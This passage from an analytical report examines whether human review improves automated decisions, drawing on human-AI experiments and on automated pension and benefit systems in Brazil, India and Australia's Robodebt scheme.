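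*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments from many fields. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the analysis updates itself as new papers appear.

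| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly older predictive models | Generative AI only |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but people and AI together usually do worse than the stronger of the two would alone. A scheme whose staff now decide every claim unaided will therefore probably make better decisions if it adds AI. Where a scheme's software already decides accurately, adding a human reviewer may lower accuracy.

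The 2024 results depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations of the two beat the stronger party by 0.46 when that was the human, and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that combinations did badly in decision tasks and well in creating content, and that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss in the 2026 analysis makes it less likely that this was because people were learning to work with AI.

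Neither average can predict the effect of review at a particular pension scheme. Results varied widely between experiments, and many of the tasks did not involve approving decisions. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of 1,955 measured effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. The experiments also tested models available before publication. Today's models are often stronger, which makes it harder for a person to improve on them.

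Averaging a person's judgement with a language model's may not help either. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined forecasts about new businesses from its best human expert and its best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found the combination no better than the model's forecasts alone. But the expert and the model made their forecasts separately, so the experiment did not test whether discussion or new information would have helped.

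### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias lowers *a*, the share of errors a reviewer corrects. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) cites research on British police who believed a facial recognition system was right about three times as often as it was. An officer who trusts a system that much has little reason to look again at the suspect's face. A pension administrator could also come to trust a system too much after hundreds of correct results.

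The opposite problem, often called algorithm aversion, is distrust of good advice. It raises b, the share of right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that it affected their participants more than automation bias did. A reviewer may reject a score because she saw it fail once, or because she thinks her own experience is worth more than a formula.

Selective overriding means accepting advice that suits one's own preferences and rejecting the rest. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrongful refusals for office workers and 20% for manual workers. If both groups have the same number of wrongful refusals, she corrects 40% overall, and the overall figure hides the unfairness. In the Commission's experiment, people who had said they preferred men or Germans were more likely to choose them, whichever AI they used. AI did not strengthen these preferences,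 and even the fair AI did not remove them.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. If software decides all the straightforward ill-health claims, new staff see only the unusual ones and may never learn what an ordinary claim looks like, and experienced staff get less practice. Most experiments are too short to detect this. Costello and colleagues followed lenders for two months, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their averages don't measure whether people keep their skills.

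### What might make reviewers better?

A scheme can ask the reviewer to decide before she sees the score. She then has her own opinion to compare with it, and there is a record of whether the score changed her mind. This step is unlikely to be enough by itself. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, everyone judged each application before seeing the AI's advice, but those who used chatbots still abandoned most of their correct initial judgments when the AI was wrong.

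Another approach is to show advice only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) asked people to predict whether defendants would break the conditions of their release. A program estimated whether a risk score was likely to be more accurate than the person's own prediction, and showed the score only if it was. People made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score. The method needs many past cases with known outcomes, which a pension scheme with a few dozen ill-health claims a year does not have.

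Feedback on past decisions looks more promising than explanations. Walter describes an experiment he co-authored in which an explanation helped more people notice that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions. Feedback on earlier results helped with both. Bankers in the Commission's follow-up interviews also complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. Pension reviewers have the same problem, because nobody normally checks whether a refused claimant returned to work. A scheme could have an independent doctor reassess a sample of past claims, then show reviewers the results.

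Planted test cases provide feedback faster, since the scheme already knows the answers, but a small test is imprecise. If a reviewer catches 17 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The scheme also has to test her on correct decisions, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of errors. In 100 correct decisions, a reviewer who wrongly reverses 1% will reverse about one, and a reviewer who wrongly reverses 3% will reverse about three. A gap of two cases could easily be luck, yet the difference between a 1% and a 3% rate can determine whether review helps.

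Many organisations audit overrides, and Lu recommends clear rules for when staff may make them. But an audit of overrides alone misses the errors that a reviewer accepted. In the example of 1,000 decisions, it would find the 29 right decisions she wrongly changed but none of the 30 errors she accepted. To find those errors, an auditor must also sample the roughly 950 decisions she accepted, and a sample of 100 would contain only about three errors. If a scheme wants written reasons, it should ask for them whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the decision, so that accepting is not the easier option.

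Complicated claims require limits on reviewers' workload, since nobody can read a medical file in a minute. But extra time does not guarantee better judgement. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who used the GPT-4 chatbot spent almost three times as long on the study as people who saw only the advice, and were worse at resisting wrong advice. Extra time is more useful if reviewers can spend it getting new evidence.

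Dividing the work between people and software may be better than having a person repeat what the software has done. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. For an ill-health claim, software could check the member's service and assemble the medical records, and a person could then decide whether the illness is permanent. Each would probably be doing the part it does better, and the person would have no recommendation to copy.

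### Can a requirement for human oversight do harm?

Laws often deal with unreliable systems by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do what the policies ask of them. If people can't, the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

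Suppose a vendor offers a pension board software that gets 12% of claims wrong, and the trustees accept it because an administrator will check every result. If she corrects only a fifth of the errors, the error rate falls to 9.6% at best. The trustees would have rejected the software if they had known the checks would correct so few errors.

Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and then let the public review that justification. Like the officials who doubt that individual checks can control generative AI, he wanted institutions to take more of the responsibility. His argument was about government, but it applies equally well to a private scheme whose members cannot leave.

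Walter was less pessimistic, citing a study in which staff overruled many of a real system's mistaken scores. He proposed compulsory tests before anyone relies on human oversight in high-risk uses. The simplest test compares the results of decisions made under human oversight with those the software would have produced alone. If review does not prevent harm, the organisation should not count it as a safeguard. Walter wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act, and the final Article 14 does not require anyone to show that overseers improve outcomes.

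Testing is a sensible condition, but a small scheme can't easily meet it alone. If 60% of a reviewer's overrides were right, the scheme would need about 100 overrides to be reasonably confident that the true share was above half. At five a year, that would take 20 years. A large administrator could pool cases from many schemes, as long as they used similar software and rules. Someone would also have to establish which decisions were right. Lenders can see whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether refused ones would have. Pension schemes could ask independent experts to decide a sample of claims without seeing the software's answer or the reviewer's.

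### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Counting errors can mislead when a rare error does far more harm than the others. Suppose software approves 1,000 transfers, two of which are scams that would each cost a member £60,000. A reviewer stops one scam but wrongly delays 30 honest transfers, at a cost of £200 each. Errors rise from two to 31, but she prevents a £60,000 loss and causes £6,000 of harm through delay. After paying £10,000 for her time, the scheme and its members are £44,000 better off.

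This is a reason to weigh errors by the harm they do, but human review still needs to be tested. Rare harms are hard to measure because a scheme may go months without a scam, so planted test cases are especially useful.

Accuracy also mainly measures how well reviewers correct errors, which is only one of the nine roles described earlier. A reviewer who listens to a claimant before refusing her may treat her with more respect even if the decision stays the same, and a reviewer who signs the decision can be made to defend it. A scheme might reasonably accept a slightly higher error rate in return, but it should find out whether members agree, because respect is worth less to a claimant if the review makes a wrong refusal more likely.

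In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving a banker the final say over an AI's investment advice at a large European savings bank. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice. Customers followed it more often than advice from AI alone, particularly when the decision was riskier, and were financially better off as a result. Beliefs about the quality of the advice did not explain the difference.

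This worked out well because the advice was good. If it had been bad, the banker's involvement would have led more customers to follow it, which is the danger Green describes. A scheme that values review for dignity or accountability therefore still needs to know how accurate the decisions are. It can also let software calculate pensions without anyone redoing the arithmetic, and let a member who disagrees talk to a person with the power to correct her record and reopen the decision.

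## What happened where pension and benefit decisions were automated at scale?

Experiments show how individual reviewers behave, but not what happens when millions of people depend on a system for their income. Brazil's social security institute automatically refuses large numbers of pension and benefit claims, while India's provident fund automatically pays most early withdrawals. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which concerned welfare rather than pensions, shows what can happen when a government relies on people to challenge its software's mistakes.

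### Brazil's automatic refusals

The Instituto Nacional do Seguro Social (INSS), which pays Brazil's state pensions and several other benefits, began deciding old-age pension claims automatically in 2017. CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by the federal comptroller, describes how the software works. The software labels each claim with facts from government records, for example that the claimant has too few years of contributions. It combines these labels with the claimant's answers on the application form and the types of document attached. If the combination matches a scenario that INSS has defined, the software sends the claim to the benefit system, asks for more documents or refuses the claim. It registers that a document is attached but doesn't read it. The scenarios are fixed rules, although INSS also uses machine learning to group similar claims and find more that it could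 automate.

In 2021 the software decided 490,264 claims for the five main benefits in the audit and refused 204,275 of them, or about 42%. In 2022 it decided 1,325,387 and refused 869,558, or about 66%. Staff refused about half the claims they decided each year. Some of the increase in the software's refusal rate was probably harmless, because it was refusing claims that staff would have refused anyway. But the comptroller also found rules that produced a surge of doubtful refusals.

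Claimants of maternity pay had to answer whether they had been away from paid work since the start of their leave, and from August 2022 the software refused anyone who answered no. A woman who meant to return to her job could easily think the question was about leaving it for good. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, of which the software issued 51,883.

Under another rule, the software refused 120,220 claims for a disability benefit in 2022 because the claimant appeared to have a job. Old jobs often look current in the records because nobody entered an end date, and INSS also counted informal work that people had declared in the welfare register. At the end of December, the government stopped INSS from refusing claims solely because of such a declaration. In January 2023, staff and software together refused only 112 claims on this ground. CGU did not establish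 how many of the earlier refusals were wrong.

### How many refusals were wrong?

Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, found that 10.94% of automatic refusals from January to May 2024 were wrong, compared with 13.2% of refusals by staff in 2023, according to the Brazilian news site Anota Manaus. Correio da Manhã (2025) reported that Aroldo Cedraz, the judge in charge of the case, warned that wrongful refusals can threaten the survival of claimants and their dependants. INSS replied that its own checks had upheld 91.8% of almost 30,000 decisions. That figure is compatible with the court's findings, because INSS seems to have counted approvals as well as refusals.

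The court's figures don't show that software decides better than people, because staff handle the claims that are too complicated to automate and the two samples come from different years. Staff also had productivity targets that affected their pay, and they told the court that INSS valued output much more than quality. The court expected staff to be left with more of the hard claims as software takes over the simple ones, and it told INSS to check whether the targets still made sense.

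A later internal audit, INSS's *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026), traces many of the software's errors to answers that conflicted with the claimant's documents or official records. The auditors examined 261 refusals and found that 110, or 42%, rested on such an answer. INSS would have had to refuse some of these claims anyway, so the 42% is not an error rate. Between January and June 2025, the software decided 543,419 claims for six benefits and refused 280,231, or 52%. If 10.94% of those refusals were wrong, INSS turned down about 31,000 valid claims.

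Survivors' pensions were the worst affected, with 46 such refusals out of 60. In one case, a representative was claiming for an 11-year-old whose parent had died. When asked about "your" relationship to the dead person, the representative answered for themselves, as a child over 21 with no disability. The software refused the claim, although the 11-year-old's age was in the file. Other applicants had answered that children aged one, nine and twelve were legally emancipated, which is impossible at those ages. The software could have caught these mistakes by checking the date of birth.

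### Rural workers

Farm workers are especially exposed to automated refusals because much of their work leaves no official record. They declare the years they worked on the land, and the software checks these against government databases. INSS's rules require staff to examine any years that the databases can't confirm, and claimants can then send documents. The auditors listed nine claims that the software refused without a staff examination or a chance to send documents. In one of them, the databases confirmed just over 11 years of farm work but not another five, and the total would have been enough for a pension.

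These cases prove that the fault exists, but not how common it is. News reports give some idea of who it affects. The AI Incident Database reproduces a Rest of World report about a 55-year-old rural worker named de Brito, who is illiterate and had her daughter file her claims. INSS kept refusing them, although she said she had all the documents to prove her health condition. In an extract from the report in The Living Library, a critic of the app gives the example of land that one person owns but several families work. INSS replied that its automation follows the criteria set by law. That may be true, but software can correctly apply a legal rule to an answer the claimant gave by mistake.

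### Explanations and second chances

Refused claimants received poor explanations. Only 20 of the 261 files contained all the records that INSS's auditors considered compulsory. INSS told some people that their documents did not prove they had lived with the person who died, although nobody had read the documents. Some people who were too young for a pension received a standard letter about the requirements of the 2019 pension reform. INSS also had no document describing its 536 active scenarios, so its staff would have struggled to explain some refusals.

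A refused claimant can appeal, go to court, or wait 30 days and apply again. In the auditors' sample, 78 of the 261 applied again, one of them ten times. Fifteen people eventually had the decision reversed through a new application, and in every case a member of staff approved the claim. Formal appeals were rarer. The comptroller's figures imply that people appealed against about 5.8% of the automatic refusals issued in 2022, compared with 7.2% of those issued by staff.

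Automatic approvals also had problems, because the software left out any period of work with an unresolved query. In 29 of 60 approved pensions, the amount was lower than the estimate the claimant saw when applying. One person was shown an estimate of R$5,776 a month and received R$2,539. The estimate included periods that the claimant might have failed to prove, so the difference doesn't measure underpayment. But INSS did not give these people a chance to send evidence first. In June 2026 the TCU gave INSS 180 days to start paying the undisputed amount and telling claimants about any query that could raise it, according to JML Grupo's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026).

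INSS had aimed for software to settle 55% of claims by the end of 2025. Its only performance indicator for automation was the number of claims the software settled, which did not measure whether those decisions were correct.

### India's automatic payments

India's Employees' Provident Fund Organisation (EPFO) runs a compulsory retirement savings scheme for employees. Members can withdraw some of their savings early for purposes such as medical treatment, education, marriage or housing. These withdrawals are called "advances". EPFO began paying some medical advances automatically in April 2020. Business Today (2025) reported that EPFO raised the limit for automatic payment from 50,000 to 100,000 rupees in May 2024. EPFO raised it again, to 500,000 rupees, in June 2025. The Ministry of Labour and Employment says the process involves no humans.

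| Financial year | Advances paid automatically | Share of all advances |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 9.0 million | Not available |
| 2024–25 | 23.4 million | 59% |
| 2025–26, to 25 February | 35.2 million | Over 70% |

Outlook Money put the total for the 35.2 million payments at about 516 billion rupees, an average of roughly 14,700 rupees each. By April 2026 the automatic share was nearly 74%, Lokmat Times reported. Business Today calls the system AI-driven, but the published descriptions mostly concern checks on identity and bank details, not a model that predicts whether a claim is genuine.

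EPFO still rejects 30% of claims, down from 50%, according to Business Today, though it is unclear which types of claim this covers. Outlook Money lists mismatched personal details among the main causes. A member could be refused her savings because her name is spelled differently in EPFO's records and at the bank. EPFO has reduced the number of grounds for rejection from 44 to 18 and made it easier for members to correct their records. In 2025–26, 2.9 million members corrected their records without visiting an office. Correcting a record once is probably better than having staff review every claim that the error affects.

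It is harder to find out what happens to claims that fail the automatic checks. Outlook Money reported that staff had to handle many cases by hand under the 100,000-rupee limit. EPFO does not appear to publish how many claims fail, how many of those its staff then pay, or how much it loses to fraud. It has several layers of audit, but without their results, the growth in automatic payments is evidence that EPFO pays claims quickly but not that it decides them accurately.

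Even a correct payment reduces a member's retirement savings. At EPFO's current interest rate of 8.25%, 15,000 rupees left in the fund for 30 years would grow to about 162,000, before inflation. Human review wouldn't necessarily prevent such withdrawals, since members are entitled to the money, but easier access probably leads some members to withdraw more.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no learned model. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned in each fortnight on benefits.

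Suppose a student earns nothing for half the year and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. She then takes a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight.

- Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000.
- The average over 26 fortnights is A$1,000.
- With that income, her benefit would have been (A$1,000 − A$200) × 0.5 = A$400 lower each fortnight.
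- Her supposed debt is 13 × A$400 = A$5,200.

She actually owes nothing, because she earned nothing while she was claiming. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated a mismatch between tax and benefit records and could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes years later, and the department could use their average income if they didn't. According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, which works out to roughly A$4,000 each.

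People could challenge a debt before a tribunal, whose members repeatedly rejected income averaging. But Community Legal Centres Australia points out that the scheme continued until 2019. A ruling cancelled only the debt of the person who challenged it, and the department kept using the same method for others.

The royal commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard. A reviewer with the student's payslips could have cancelled her debt, but only someone with authority over the whole scheme could have stopped the department from using an unlawful method.

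### Does automatic approval need less human review?

An agency can automatically pay clear claims and refer doubtful ones to staff, or it can automatically refuse doubtful claims and wait for people to appeal. India's system is closer to the first approach, while Brazil's often takes the second. Robodebt resembled the second because it left people to disprove a debt.

Automatic approval needs far less human review than checking every claim, but more than automatic refusal. At ten minutes each, checking India's 35.2 million automatic advances would take about 5.9 million hours, the work of more than 3,000 full-time staff. To compare automatic approval with automatic refusal, suppose software receives 100,000 claims and finds 70,000 clearly valid and 30,000 doubtful. Suppose 11% of the doubtful claims are valid and 6% of refused claimants appeal. Both rates are close to the Brazilian figures,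 although those come from different years and benefits.

| | Doubtful claims referred | Doubtful claims refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a person reviews | 30,000 | 1,800 |
| Valid claims among the doubtful ones | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Valid claims that no person reviews | 0 | At least 1,500 |

Even if every appeal came from someone with a valid claim, 1,500 valid claims would never reach a reviewer. Automatic refusal needs so little review because most people who are refused, including many with valid claims, don't appeal.

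Some of them would apply again or sue, which would correct more errors but use up some of the saving. If each referral takes half an hour, 30,000 of them take 15,000 hours. The 1,800 appeals would take as long if each needed a little over eight hours, which is plausible for a court case but probably not for an internal appeal. Litigation is common enough to matter in Brazil, where courts ordered about 16% of the benefits granted under the main state pension system in 2023.

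Referring a case to staff doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. INSS staff were wrong in 13.2% of their refusals, and the experiments on human review give little reason to expect rushed reviewers elsewhere to do much better.

Automatic approval can let wrong and fraudulent payments through. If 1% of the money India paid out automatically went to fraudsters, the loss would be about 5 billion rupees in under 11 months. At 0.1%, it would be about 500 million rupees. There is no public evidence for either rate.

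The value of a check depends on the sum at stake. Suppose a check costs 50 rupees and catches every wrong payment. It would pay for itself on an average advance of 14,700 rupees if more than about one claim in 290 were wrong, and on an advance of 500,000 rupees if more than one in 10,000 were. EPFO has raised its automatic limit tenfold since early 2024, so it has removed human checks from some of the claims where they were most likely to be worth the money.

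Wrongly granting a lifelong pension costs much more than wrongly paying an average advance. A pension of R$1,500 a month comes to R$360,000 over 20 years. A benefit agency therefore can't approve doubtful pension claims just to save time, but it can ask for the missing document or refer the claim before refusing it.

The TCU's order suggests a useful compromise when only the amount is in doubt. If a private scheme's records confirm 26 years of service and the member claims 28, the scheme could start paying for 26 at once, so that she has an income while she looks for her old payslips. It could also tell her which two years are missing and have a person examine her evidence.

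### How far do these cases apply to private pensions?

None of these cases shows how often private pension schemes make wrong decisions, and no comparable audit of private schemes seems to exist, so their error rates could be lower or higher. INSS's software decided about 3,000 claims a day in the first half of 2025. A small private scheme can have someone read every refusal, but a large administrator that uses one system for many schemes may have problems more like INSS's.

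The cases also offer little evidence about decisions that call for discretion. INSS and EPFO apply the same rules to everyone, whereas trustees may have to choose between a widow and a new partner. All three systems relied mainly on fixed rules, so they aren't evidence about learned models that score ill-health claims, or about AI agents. Measuring how many errors the reviewers prevented would require comparing similar claims with and without human review, which no one did.

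Private schemes share some of the conditions that caused these errors. They hold old employment records with missing dates, their forms use terms that members may not understand, and they sometimes reclaim overpayments from years ago. Before a scheme lets software refuse claims based on answers to its claim form, it could ask 20 members to fill in the form and explain what they thought each question meant.
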